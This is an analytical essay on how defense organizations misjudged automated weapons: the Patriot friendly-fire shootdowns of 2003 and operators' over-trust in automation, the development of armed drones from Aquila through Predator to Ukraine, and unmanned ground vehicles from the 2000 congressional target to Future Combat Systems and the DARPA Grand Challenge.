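The crew had one automatic way to check, an electronic signal that prompts an aircraft to identify itself as friendly. The Tornado didn't respond. Its equipment had a fault, probably in the power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a second, simpler identification signal. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through another battery and knew little about nearby air traffic.

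The crew fired, and both men in the Tornado died. The British inquiry said the crew had about a minute to decide, but an Army researcher later estimated less than ten seconds. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed. The crew had followed their rules, and US Central Command found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

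### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch, so they kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how this safeguard failed on 2 April.

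The system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, apparently because of electromagnetic interference with the radar. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare the launchers, but the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor was a new model, the PAC-3, which searches for its target with its own radar and destroys it by hitting it. With no missile to find, it hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

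Earlier accounts say that the system mistook the F/A-18 for a missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that two batteries had made this mistake and that the soldiers had violated launch procedures. Hawley says the computer never classified the plane, and he doubts that the crew knew they had hit it. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he could have stopped the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

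Both shootdowns depended on the large number of friendly flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every ballistic missile the Patriots engaged. If the system made a fatal mistake on one sortie in 20,000, it would shoot down about two friendly planes in a war of that size. The chance that a Patriot would shoot down any given flight was therefore tiny, yet two of the 11 American Patriot engagements were against friendly aircraft. An operator who knew only that the computer was usually right could badly overestimate how likely a particular alarm was to be real.

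### What Hawley found about trust

The Defense Science Board concluded that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. The board thought this suited a heavy missile attack, but not a war with few enemy missiles and thousands of friendly planes, and it recommended giving operators more control. It was not surprised that the identification signals performed poorly, because exercises had shown this many times. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported on an earlier Army briefing that made similar points and advised crews not to leave the system on automatic.

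In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, asked Hawley's laboratory how the Patriot force had got into this position, complaining of operators' "absolute trust in automation." Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reported that the system had already misclassified aircraft and missiles in a series of operational tests. Software updates had not fully fixed the problem, and crews did not learn about it in training. Testers assumed that operators would catch the computer's mistakes, but no one had tested whether they could. Researchers call unwarranted reliance on a machine's recommendations automation bias and have studied it experimentally in other settings.

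Hawley did not put most of the blame on the crews. The Army trained them in routine drills and often put inexperienced people in the key positions. The operators had gradually become supervisors of a computer, and people are bad at that job, which requires long periods of attention and then a very quick decision. Hawley also criticized his own profession because its earlier assessments of the Patriot had concentrated on matters such as controls and displays.

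The Army added more oversight of decisions to fire, taught crews that the system could be wrong, and included incidents like those of 2003 in training. But in a 2006 test of new software, Hawley's team still often saw friendly-fire errors and the conditions that caused them. He wrote in 2017 that the Army had not made training much longer and that crews still moved on before they became expert.

### Whether the belief of 1991 led to the reliance of 2003

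Hawley wrote in 2007 that the Patriot's "seeming success" against Scuds in 1991 had emboldened the Army, whose crews learned to trust the system "without question." In 2017 he wrote that self-congratulation after the war had led to complacency, and complacency to unwarranted trust in the automatic mode. The timing fits his account. When the Army first deployed the Patriot, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode, whose rules the designers had adapted from a system for shooting down nuclear missiles. The Army first used the automatic mode in combat against the Scuds and made it normal practice afterwards.

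Hawley is a well-placed witness. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning against this reliance, and the Army ignored it. A technical specialist from the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003. But being ignored may have inclined him to see a direct link between the two wars, and he cites no order or training document that used the results of 1991 to justify the automatic mode. The British inquiry found that crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system," and the Defense Science Board also described their trust, but neither attributed it to the Scud engagements of 1991.

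There were other reasons to rely on the computer. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an interception, so some automation was unavoidable. Some Army officers had preferred the automatic mode since before the Patriot entered service, and its developers had expected automation to reduce the need for training. The link with 1991 is plausible, but it rests mainly on one expert's account, and these other causes could explain much of the reliance.

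In 1992 the House committee warned that soldiers might die because they trusted Patriots to stop missiles that would get through. In 2003 the missiles did not get through, and the misplaced trust was in the system's ability to tell a missile from an airplane. Even a perfect record against Scuds would have been almost no evidence of that ability. The relevant evidence came from the operational tests, and the Army had the results before the war.

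## Armed drones: the capability that was underrated

Drones are the clearest case of defense organizations underestimating a machine. A 2001 Pentagon report predicted that the United States might have 290 of them by 2010. By then it had nearly 8,000, according to Breaking Defense. The comparison is a little unfair, because the forecast covered only three types and most of the 8,000 were small models that soldiers launch by hand. But Air Force planners who worked with drones every day also set targets that the service passed years early.

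The doubts had a basis. In the 1980s the Army spent more than a billion dollars on a drone that hardly ever completed its mission.

### Aquila

The Army first wanted Aquila to be a propeller-driven drone, small enough for four soldiers to carry, that would send commanders live video of what was over the next hill. According to *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Rodrigues, 1997), a GAO official's testimony to Congress, the Army then also required it to find individual targets by day and night, mark them with a laser for guided shells, correct the aim of ordinary artillery, and survive Soviet air defenses. These requirements conflicted. To survive, the drone needed a jam-resistant radio link, but that link degraded the video, so operators had more trouble finding targets.

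According to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, neither the miniature jam-resistant link nor the day-and-night sensor existed when the Pentagon committed to the program in 1979. GAO had reported design trouble and delays as early as 1977. The development schedule grew from 43 months to 95. The estimated cost rose from $563 million to about $2 billion while the planned number of aircraft fell from 780 to 376, which raised the cost per aircraft, including development, from $0.7 million to about $5.4 million.

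Soldiers flew Aquila in an operational test at Fort Hood, Texas, in the winter of 1986–87. To complete a mission, they had to launch on time, finish the flight, find the target, direct artillery onto it and recover the aircraft. They did all of this on seven of 105 flights, according to GAO's *Aquila Remotely Piloted Vehicle* (1987).

| Task | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Launch within an hour | 80 percent | 34 percent |
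| Complete the flight once launched | 70 percent | 84 percent |
| Find groups of stationary vehicles | 30 percent | 12 percent |

The aircraft flew fairly well, and most of the trouble was in launching it and seeing anything useful from it. Test officials compared the search to looking through a soda straw. Operators found 22 percent of the stationary targets in the open and about 10 percent of those under camouflage nets. The Army's standard was also low, since a system that barely met every criterion would have completed at most 24 percent of its missions. The results left out enemy fire, although a simulated air defense weapon had locked onto the aircraft.

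The Pentagon called GAO's criticism too harsh and blamed most of the problems on troops who did not yet know how to use the system. GAO agreed that training would help but thought the launch failures, poor detection and vulnerability came mainly from the system itself. The Army soon abandoned the program.

### Whether Aquila put officers off drones

Distrust of drones predated Aquila's failure. In 1978 the House Armed Services Committee complained that the Pentagon could not get new drones into service. Hautala (1981), in *Need to Maximize RPV Use Where Suited to Save Lives and Dollars*, reported a GAO survey of 85 people in the field, about 90 percent of whom replied. Respondents thought users' reluctance held drones back more than any technical problem, and some said officers found drones drab compared with crewed aircraft.

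The Pentagon objected, with some justification, that these witnesses were biased, since most of them belonged to an association for unmanned vehicles. They did not think the technology was a major barrier, even though Aquila's engineers were then struggling with parts that did not yet exist. Yet even these enthusiasts considered drones less suitable for attack than for reconnaissance or acting as decoys.

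The Pentagon kept buying drones after Aquila failed. The Navy, impressed by Israel's drones, had begun buying an Israeli-American model called Pioneer in 1986. Many Pioneers crashed, and the Navy had to spend $50 million to bring them up to a "minimum essential capability," but in 1991 it used them to find Iraqi targets for battleship guns. Later programs did worse. By April 1997 the Pentagon had spent more than $2 billion on eight drone programs since 1979, about half of it on Aquila, and only Pioneer had entered operational service. The American record therefore supported officers who discounted drones in the mid-1990s. Aquila probably strengthened an existing prejudice against drones, but no source shows that it caused one.

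### How Predator got its missile

Predator came from outside the Air Force's programs. General Atomics, a private company, derived it from an earlier drone and first flew it in July 1994. A Navy-led office managed it, and a Pentagon reconnaissance office funded it. Civilian reformers had created the reconnaissance office because the services kept failing to field drones. *Predator's Big Safari* (Whittle, 2011) describes the aircraft as lighter than an economy car, with a four-cylinder engine and a top speed of 120 knots.

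Many Air Force pilots disdained drones, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. But General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force chief of staff and himself a fighter pilot, campaigned to get the Predator because the service was retiring its reconnaissance jets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Big UAV Lie, Demolished* disputes that pilots resisted drones, citing a history by Thomas Ehrhard which found that the Air Force had supplied two-thirds of the money spent on them. The Air Force Association, which promotes the service, publishes the magazine and also published Ehrhard's history and Whittle's paper. Still, Fogleman's campaign is good evidence that the leadership wanted a reconnaissance drone, though arming one took longer.

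In 1996 the House passed a provision for $10 million to test guided weapons with a drone. The Pentagon opposed it, and Congress dropped it. In the Kosovo war of 1999, controllers in Italy could see Serbian tanks on video from the Predator drone, but could direct pilots to them only by describing the scenery. Big Safari, an Air Force office exempt from most of the usual buying procedures, fitted Predator with a laser that could mark targets, and flew the first modified aircraft over a test range in just under three weeks. After the war the Air Force removed the lasers and put them in storage because a laser was not an official requirement for Predator.

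General John Jumper, who had commanded the Air Force in Europe during the war, was furious when he found out. In June 2000 he ordered Big Safari to arm Predator with Hellfire, a 100-pound Army missile already in production. Nobody knew what the missile's exhaust would do to such a light aircraft. Officials also worried that an armed drone might count as a cruise missile banned by a 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union.

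That same month Ehrhard, then an Air Force colonel, finished a doctoral dissertation in which he wrote that Predator's "long-term viability remains in question." He argued that drones could not take on attack missions until they were as reliable as crewed aircraft. He was right about their reliability. In 2001 the independent test office found Predator "not operationally effective or suitable," much the same verdict it had given on the Sergeant York. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Little Predator That Could*, the Pentagon had lost about 20 of them, mostly over enemy territory. Crews worked around the faults, for example by grounding the drones in bad weather, as AccessWDUN, a local news site, reported in 2002.

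On 7 October 2001, the first night of the war in Afghanistan, a crew in a ground station at CIA headquarters in Virginia fired a Hellfire missile from a Predator near Kandahar. The strike destroyed a vehicle and killed two or so men, presumably bodyguards of the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. The United States had only two armed Predators in the region because a third had crashed before the war began.

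Ehrhard had judged drones by the standard of crewed aircraft. When a Predator crashed, no pilot died, so commanders could accept losses that would have grounded a fighter. A Pentagon briefing given after Kosovo, archived by the Federation of American Scientists, already used the term "attritable" for aircraft cheap enough to lose. The Taliban also had little that could shoot a Predator down, so its slowness mattered less than its ability to stay over a target for most of a day.

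### Gates and the patrols

In December 2001 President Bush said the military did not have enough unmanned vehicles. The Pentagon's stock grew from 167 in 2002 to nearly 7,500 in 2010, and its yearly spending on them rose from $284 million in 2000 to $3.3 billion in 2010, according to *U.S. Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Gertler 2012). But commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan wanted Predators and the larger Reapers, and the Air Force had only 215 of them by the time of that report.

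The Air Force counts this work in patrols. One patrol keeps an aircraft over an area around the clock and normally takes four aircraft.

| When | Patrols |
|---|---|
| Spring 2007 | about 12 |
| May 2008 | 24 |
| About 2009 | 34 |
| 2014 | 65 |
| 2015 | 65, then 60 |

Counts for 2008 vary, probably because the number rose during the year and some counts include Reapers. FlightGlobal's *US Air Force highlights UAV staffing strain* gives 21, and SatNews (2014) gives 33.

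On 21 April 2008, Defense Secretary Robert Gates told Air Force officers that getting more surveillance aircraft to the wars had been "like pulling teeth," because people were "stuck in old ways of doing business." He set up a task force to speed things up. According to FlightGlobal, he said three days later that he had meant the bureaucracy of all the services, not just the Air Force's.

The Air Force could reply that it was ahead of schedule, since its 24th Predator patrol began on 1 May and the Pentagon's goal had been 21 by 2010, according to DVIDS's *Predator Combat Air Patrols Double in One Year* (2008). Crews in the United States flew the aircraft by satellite while small teams overseas handled takeoffs and landings, which let the service commit 85 percent of its Predators to combat instead of about 30 percent. Both sides had a case, because the goal itself was wrong. Planners had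 set it before they knew how many ground units would ask for live video.

The drones also needed many people, about 82 for a set of four Predators, according to the fact sheet *RQ-/MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*. The Air Force flew 65 patrols with resources for 55, and its drone pilots flew three times as many hours as pilots of crewed aircraft. This supports the officers who had warned that unmanned aircraft would not be as cheap as they looked.

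By then some thought the Air Force had gone too far with drones. The DoD Inspector General's *Air Force Did Not Justify the Need for MQ-9 Reaper Procurement Quantities* (2014) criticized a plan to buy 401 Reapers for an estimated $76.8 billion. In 2013 General Mike Hostage, who ran Air Combat Command, had called Predator and Reaper "useless" against an enemy with strong air defenses, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *End of 65 Caps*.

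### Small drones before and after 2022

By 2021 Western armies had many small drones but used nearly all of them for reconnaissance. American infantry had the hand-launched Raven, and brigades had the larger Shadow. The Army began considering requirements for Shadow's replacement in 2018. It wanted an aircraft that needed no runway and that soldiers could repair themselves. Defense News' *Army halts tactical UAS competition without clear plan forward* (2025) reports that as late as 2024 the general in charge of the Army's equipment budget said the replacement might carry a lethal payload "potentially in the future." American troops did have Switchblade, a small drone that flies into its target and explodes, but only in modest numbers.

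Defense organizations had a clear warning in 2016 and 2017, when Islamic State fighters in Mosul dropped grenades from consumer drones. General Raymond Thomas, the head of US Special Operations Command, said in 2017 that the enemy had for a time held the advantage in the air just above the battlefield, although American jets controlled the sky. The Pentagon responded mainly by looking for ways to shoot such drones down, and did little to give its own infantry armed ones.

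After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, both armies came to use small drones by the hundreds of thousands. Many are "first-person view" drones, which a pilot wearing video goggles flies into a soldier or vehicle. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, did fieldwork with Ukrainian units and estimated in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. In January 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that drones were destroying more than 80 percent of Russian targets, and that Ukrainian units had recorded about 820,000 drone hits on video in 2025.

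The two figures count different things, so they do not establish a trend. Zelensky's total also has some of the weaknesses of the truck counts in Laos. A hit is not always a kill, and filmed hits earn Ukrainian units points that they can exchange for equipment. Drones, unlike artillery, film their own attacks, which probably inflates their share. Some of the vehicles they destroyed had already hit mines. Ukraine also relied on drones partly because it was short of shells. But video is better evidence than a pilot's claim, and even half the share Zelensky gave would be far above what Western armies had planned for.

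Western militaries have changed what they buy, but so far the US Army has canceled old programs faster than it has replaced them. In February 2024 it dropped a planned scout helicopter, citing lessons from Ukraine, and began phasing out two older drones, according to Flying's *Army Scraps Future Attack and Reconnaissance Aircraft Program*. Rosenberg's *US Army cancels Future Tactical UAS programme* reports that in May 2025 the Army canceled its seven-year search for a replacement for the Shadow drone and stopped buying Gray Eagle, its version of Predator. The Pentagon has meanwhile ordered cheap drones through programs such as Replicator.

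### What the sceptics got right

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) that armed drones would spread more slowly than most people expected, because advanced drones are hard to design and make and an army also needs the organization and infrastructure to use them. They showed that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt them. Aquila and the 82 people Predator required both fit their argument.

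Skeptics of armed drones underrated how much of the industrial problem civilian manufacturers would solve. A Ukrainian unit could buy a Chinese camera drone instead of developing one, and its operators could finish a course in as little as five days, according to Defense One (2024). The skeptics' argument that drones also require organizational change has held up better. Ukraine had to train thousands of pilots, build workshops near the front that changed designs every few weeks, and, in February 2024, create a separate branch of its armed forces for drones, so an army that only bought the same machines would not get the same results.

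In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Antonio Calcara and colleagues studied the fighting in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory that Armenia and Azerbaijan fought over in 2020. They concluded that drones are vulnerable to air defenses and jamming, and succeed only with support from other forces. Within months, the performance of Ukraine's Turkish-made TB2 drones, which resemble Predators, supported this conclusion. The TB2s hit Russian columns in the first weeks of the war but did much less near the front once Russia had organized its air defenses.

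Part of this argument does not apply to small drones, which fly too low and cost too little to justify an expensive missile. Jamming still stopped large numbers of them. Watling and Reynolds found that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person view drones failed to reach their targets, and that drones worked best together with artillery. This supports Calcara and colleagues' argument that drones need other forces. It is weaker support for their claim that drones have not revolutionized war, since a weapon can depend on other forces and still change how armies fight. Soldiers in Ukraine can no longer gather vehicles within several miles of the front without expecting an attack.

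### The machine, its price and its use

Skeptics were mostly right about the aircraft's weaknesses. Aquila failed, Predators crashed, and neither Predator nor the TB2 could survive against good air defenses. But the skeptics misjudged how Predator would be used. They expected a poor substitute for a reconnaissance jet or a bomber, and it turned out to be good at watching one house for twenty hours and then attacking it.

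Defense organizations' larger mistake with small drones was misjudging cost at scale. If a drone costs about $500 and only 20 to 40 percent reach their targets, each one that does costs roughly $1,250 to $2,500. Such a drone would fail an operational test like Aquila's, which measured how often a single flight completed its mission, but an army could buy about 3,600 of them for the $1.8 million price of one Aquila.

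Nearly all of these drones had a human pilot. The Mitchell Institute (2021), the Air Force Association's research arm, objects to the word "drone" because it suggests an autonomy that these aircraft do not have. Aquila's autopilot and automatic landing system worked reasonably well, but its mission failed when a person had to find a tank through a poor camera. Better cameras, satellite links and cheap electronics later solved much of that problem. Software has begun to steer some small drones through the last few hundred meters, where jamming is worst, but most of the hits in Ukraine came from pilots watching a screen. The doubters underrated what a person could do with a remotely controlled aircraft, so the success of these drones is only weak evidence that officers have also underrated machines that choose their own actions.

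## Unmanned ground vehicles and the one-third target of 2000

An unmanned aircraft flies through mostly empty air, but an unmanned ground vehicle has to deal with ditches, trees and mud, and hills and buildings block its radio signal. The US armed forces had very few unmanned ground vehicles in 2000, when Congress set a goal of making a third of the Army's future combat vehicles unmanned by 2015.

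### What the law required

Section 220 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2001, part of *Public Law 106-398*, set a goal for the armed forces to field "unmanned, remotely controlled technology." The goal was for a third of the "operational deep strike force aircraft fleet" to be unmanned by 2010, and "one-third of the operational ground combat vehicles" by 2015.

The definitions at the end of the section made both targets smaller than they sound. The ground target covered only vehicles the Army would buy through Future Combat Systems, a program that had barely begun. The deep strike fleet was defined as the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft plus at least 30 new unmanned aircraft, and 30 would be a third of the fleet only if it had no more than 60 crewed aircraft. The ground vehicles did not have to be autonomous, since one that a soldier steered by radio also counted.

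An earlier Senate bill, S. 2550, had covered a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles and would have given DARPA $200 million, but the final law gave it $100 million. Some people remembered a larger goal than the one Congress passed. In 2020 FedScoop, a government technology news site, described it as 30 percent of all Army vehicles having no driver.

### The sponsors' evidence

The target came from John Warner, the Virginia Republican who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. The reasons he gave in Government Executive's *Senate chairman pushes unmanned warfare* (2000) were mostly political. No American had died in combat in the Kosovo war, and he thought the country would never again accept casualties like those of Vietnam. He also hoped advanced equipment would attract recruits. He conceded that the dates "are a challenge," but said somebody occasionally has to take out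 a shotgun and "fire it into the heavens to get somebody's attention."

Other people gave the technical reassurance. Paul Hoeper, who was in charge of buying the Army's weapons, said developing unmanned ground vehicles by 2015 would not be a problem, though using them well would be. Philip Condit, Boeing's chief executive, thought the technology could come fairly quickly and that the hard part would be paying for it. Both had an interest in the answer. The Army wanted lighter vehicles, and a vehicle without a crew needs much less armor. Boeing was developing an unmanned bomber and later helped manage Future Combat Systems.

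Neither man cited a test of a robot vehicle. DARPA had tried to build one, the Autonomous Land Vehicle, but the effort ended in 1988 without giving the Army anything to use. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2000) linked the initiative to the lessons of Kosovo, but Kosovo was an air campaign and so offered weak evidence about driving across country.

Warner was using the target partly as a signal, so it is hard to say how much he believed in the dates. According to *Senators Love Robots* (2006), an article on Military.com, nobody had expected the services to meet them. The committee still wanted to go further that year, and proposed requiring the Pentagon to certify, before developing any new crewed system, that an unmanned one could not do the job.

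### The warning of 2002

The Army's acquisition office hired the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to judge whether unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs) could be ready for Future Combat Systems. The Army wanted the vehicles in service as early as 2010. In *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), the council found it "unclear whether UGV technologies can be developed rapidly enough." It noted that unmanned aircraft, which operate in much simpler surroundings, had taken more than 40 years to reach a rudimentary stage.

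The council imagined four robots, each needing more autonomy than the one before, and estimated how far the technology was from each.

| Example | What it would do | Road speed to aim for |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher | Explore buildings and tunnels under remote control | not given |
| Donkey | Carry supplies, following soldiers or going ahead of them | 40 km/h |
| Wingman | Accompany a crewed vehicle and carry out missions on its own | 100 km/h |
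| Hunter-Killer | Find and attack the enemy as part of a networked team | 120 km/h |

All but the Searcher had to travel largely on their own, and the main obstacle was perception, the ability to work out from sensor data what lies ahead. The National Research Council found "no evidence" that existing systems could make a militarily useful trip across country, at useful speeds, in combat. Nobody had evaluated their off-road perception on unknown ground, at night, in bad weather or in smoke. The systems could not reliably detect ditches and holes. Developers also had no agreed way to measure how well a perception program worked, so they couldn't tell which programs were best or which faults to fix first.

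The council doubted that robots would save manpower. Without better perception, each vehicle would probably need four or more people to operate and maintain it, and that number was unlikely to fall close to one before 2025. The council thought the Army command that represented future users had good reason to be skeptical when advocates promised to replace soldiers.

The council thought ground robots could save lives by taking over some of the most dangerous jobs. It recommended building a few experimental vehicles, refining them together with soldiers, and putting one manager in charge. It noted that the existing managers could meet their objectives "with or without a dollar of investment" in robot technology.

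### A force built around a network

The Army instead made ground robots part of Future Combat Systems, the largest acquisition program it had ever planned, which was to equip whole brigades from scratch. According to GAO's *Issues Facing the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2003), the program had 18 kinds of equipment joined by a wireless network. Eight were crewed vehicles and three were ground robots: a small one that a soldier could carry, a supply carrier called the Mule, and an armed vehicle. The rest were drones, sensors, launchers and munitions. Each brigade-size unit would need 690 of these systems.

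The design relied on information in place of heavy armor. The Army wanted to fly its vehicles to a crisis within days, so they had to weigh a fraction as much as existing tanks. Light vehicles cannot survive many hits, so drones, robots and sensors would find the enemy first, the network would pass on the location, and the brigade would fire before the enemy saw it. If the enemy did fire, a device on the vehicle would destroy the incoming round, and the armor would only have to stop what was left. If the sensors or the network failed, crews would be fighting in thinly protected vehicles.

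Nextgov's *Future Combat pushed to next decade* (2003) reported that Pete Aldridge, the under secretary of defense for acquisition, signed the decision to start development, which GAO dates to 17 May 2003. At most seven of the 31 critical technology areas had reached readiness level 6, one step below the level that GAO treats as mature. Four were below level 5. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009) lists 52 separate technologies at the start, with ten at level 6 and none at level 7. The two counts divide the technology differently, but in both, more than three-quarters of the items were below level 6.

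The Army knew the scores, and GAO praised the way it had determined them. A panel of senior experts confirmed the scores but concluded that the program could begin. The Army planned to keep improving the technologies during development and to change the requirements if some did not work out. This plan suited the program badly because the light vehicles would be safe only if several unfinished technologies worked at the same time. It would have been reasonable for a vehicle that did not depend on its new technologies.

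A month before the decision, GAO had briefed Army and Pentagon officials on ways to lower the risk, such as maturing the key technologies first. It had also warned that the Army planned to develop many systems and a network in less time than the Pentagon usually needed for one advanced system. Officials later raised no objection to GAO's findings, but development had already begun.

### What the Army found out by 2009

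| Readiness level | May 2003 | August 2006 | July 2007 | January 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or higher | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 10 | 34 | 30 | 37 |
| 5 or lower | 42 | 11 | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 52 | 46 | 44 | 44 |

The Army's own ratings show real progress, though slower than planned. Part of the improvement came from removing eight technologies from the list. Independent reviewers had not yet confirmed 13 of the ratings at level 6.

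The robots had ordinary engineering problems. The Mule was too heavy, and the Army didn't settle the issue until about ten months after the design review. The small robot had to run for six hours on a battery but managed 5.4 hours at best. The network was a bigger uncertainty. Testers had linked 30 radios, while a brigade might need 5,000, and this type of network slows down as it grows. The Army had simulated the central idea, seeing and shooting first, but had not convincingly demonstrated it in the field. GAO added that the gaps reflected how immature the program was and were not necessarily avoidable mistakes.

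The Army later commissioned a history from the RAND Corporation, a research organization. *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012) found that the most ambitious early requirements had little technical analysis behind them, and that the Army had not analyzed most requirements before development began. In 2001, the Army had halved the time allowed for writing them. The only requirements it refused to trade away were that each crewed vehicle weigh less than 20 tons ready for combat and fit in a C-130 transport plane. Experts warned that 20 tons was too close to the most a C-130 could carry. RAND describes the rule as a "forcing function," meant to push designers toward lighter vehicles rather than to state what was achievable. Clinton Kelly had set speed targets for DARPA's robot vehicle in much the same spirit.

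By March 2009 the program had used about 60 percent of its development money, with the most expensive work still to come. The Army estimated the total cost at $159 billion. Later accounts usually put actual spending at $18 billion to $20 billion. In April, Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced that he would cancel the crewed vehicles. He argued that their design, which relied on information to make up for thin armor, did not reflect the close fighting and roadside bombs of Iraq and Afghanistan. The Pentagon ended the program that year and moved some of its parts into smaller programs.

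Future Combat Systems is better evidence about the Army's faith in networks than about robots. The crewed vehicles and radios caused most of the program's problems, and the armed robots never reached operational testing.

### The Autonomous Navigation System

The Autonomous Navigation System, the part of the program closest to autonomy, continued for two years after the program ended. It was a set of sensors, computers and software meant to let a vehicle partly drive itself over difficult ground, and General Dynamics Robotic Systems was the contractor.

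The Army kept postponing, canceling or replacing the vehicles the system was meant for, according to a GAO timeline. In 2003 it expected to install the system on two armed robots, two versions of the Mule and the whole family of crewed vehicles. It postponed the heavier armed robot in 2007 and canceled the crewed vehicles and both Mules in 2009. In 2010 it replaced the remaining armed robot with a new design, the Multi-Mission Unmanned Ground Vehicle, which would also deal with roadside bombs. *Army Review Leads To Cancellation Of MM-UGV, Related Systems* (Bertuca, 2011) reports that a memorandum of 29 July 2011 ordered the Army to cancel that vehicle and the technology that went with it.

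The technical record was better than this history suggests. GAO's *Cancellation of the Army's Autonomous Navigation System* (2012) reports that the contractor had finished almost all the hardware and most of the software, but not the software for the most advanced functions, which was potentially the hardest part. In demonstrations, the system had avoided obstacles and followed a leading vehicle over varied terrain, but it had not reached independent testing.

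The evidence for canceling it was also thin. Because it was short of time, a review team compared the system with alternatives, some of them commercial, without running field trials or relying on test data. According to GAO, the team did recognize that this system, unlike some of the others, was designed for off-road use. The Army had also failed to get an official requirement for such a vehicle approved, although commanders in the field were asking for robots to deal with bombs. The Army had planned to spend about $2.5 billion on the system and its last vehicle, a figure that does not show how much it had already spent.

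The military did not come close to meeting either target in the 2000 law. The Air Force's stealth bombers all still had crews in 2010, and by 2015 the Army had not fielded any of the combat vehicles that the law counted. In 2020 the Army's chief of staff told senators that the service was "aggressively pursuing" ground robots that would work alongside crewed vehicles. Margarita Konaev, a researcher at Georgetown University, told FedScoop that such robots shift the work of supervision from commanders to people below them rather than removing it. In May 2025 the Army canceled the competition for its next Robotic Combat Vehicle. *Senate authorizers still want the Army to buy six RCVs next year* (Minadeo, 2025) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee responded by adding $19 million for six more.

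### The Grand Challenge

DARPA pursued the same goal by offering a $1 million prize. On 13 March 2004, 15 vehicles set out to drive 142 miles through the Mojave Desert with nobody aboard or steering. The best, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered 7.4 miles, about 5 percent of the course, before it got stuck on a bend, and nobody won the prize.

DARPA repeated the race on 8 October 2005, with a 132-mile course and a $2 million prize. Five vehicles finished. A Stanford team won with Stanley, a modified Volkswagen that took just under seven hours and averaged about 19 miles an hour. All but one of the 23 starters got farther than the best vehicle of 2004.

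Vehicles in both races used laser scanners, cameras and satellite positioning, and these sensors had not changed much in the 19 months between the races. The teams had more time to test in the desert, and Stanford's main advance was in software. A laser scanner detects an obstacle by comparing the heights of nearby points on the ground. When the vehicle bounces, small errors in its estimated tilt make flat ground look like a wall. Stanford's program accounted for how those errors grow between measurements. The team then tuned it by having a person drive and treating any ground the driver crossed as safe. By the team's own figures, the share of safe ground that the program wrongly marked as blocked fell from 12.6 percent to 0.002 percent. The lasers had a short range, so the software also learned how safe ground looked in camera images and searched for the same surface farther ahead.

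DARPA kept the 2005 route secret until about two hours before the start, so no team could adapt its software to a particular road the way Martin Marietta's engineers had in the 1980s. That makes the race better evidence than most demonstrations. But the vehicles drove in daylight, mostly on dirt roads, along a corridor DARPA had marked with satellite coordinates, and no enemy tried to stop them. Stanley averaged about 31 kilometers an hour, below the speed the National Research Council had set for its supply Donkey. The race showed that perception could improve much faster than the record before 2004 suggested, but it did not test the conditions that had worried the council.

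### Uran-9 in Syria

Russia's Uran-9 is a tracked vehicle of about ten tons with a 30 mm cannon and antitank missiles. Operators drive it by radio from a truck. It appeared in the Red Square parade of May 2018, and Russian officials said it had been to Syria. That year a researcher from the Defense Ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute described its trials at a military conference.

The operators lost control of the vehicle 17 times for up to a minute, and twice for up to an hour and a half. Among low buildings the radio link worked over only 300 to 500 meters, although the designers had planned for several kilometers. The cannon was slow to fire six times and failed once. The sights could find targets at no more than about two kilometers, and the vehicle could not shoot accurately while moving. The researcher concluded that ground robots were unlikely to be able to carry out ordinary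 combat missions in the next 10 to 15 years.

This evidence is fairly strong because it came from the ministry's own institute and contradicted the ministry's publicity. But it concerns one early model in a short trial. The Russian army reportedly still took the vehicle into service in 2019. Several of the faults were in the gun and the sights, which better engineering could fix. The radio link is a harder problem for any remotely controlled ground vehicle, because the operator must stay in contact with it where terrain and jamming make contact difficult.

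### Ground robots in Ukraine

By 2025 attack drones had made the roads behind the Ukrainian front so dangerous that trucks often could not use them. Ukrainian units began sending small unmanned electric vehicles instead, many of which carry a few hundred kilograms at most. Some bring ammunition, food and water to forward positions and carry wounded soldiers back. Others lay mines, clear them or carry a machine gun. The vehicles are cheap enough to lose, and units expect to lose many to drones, mines and mud.

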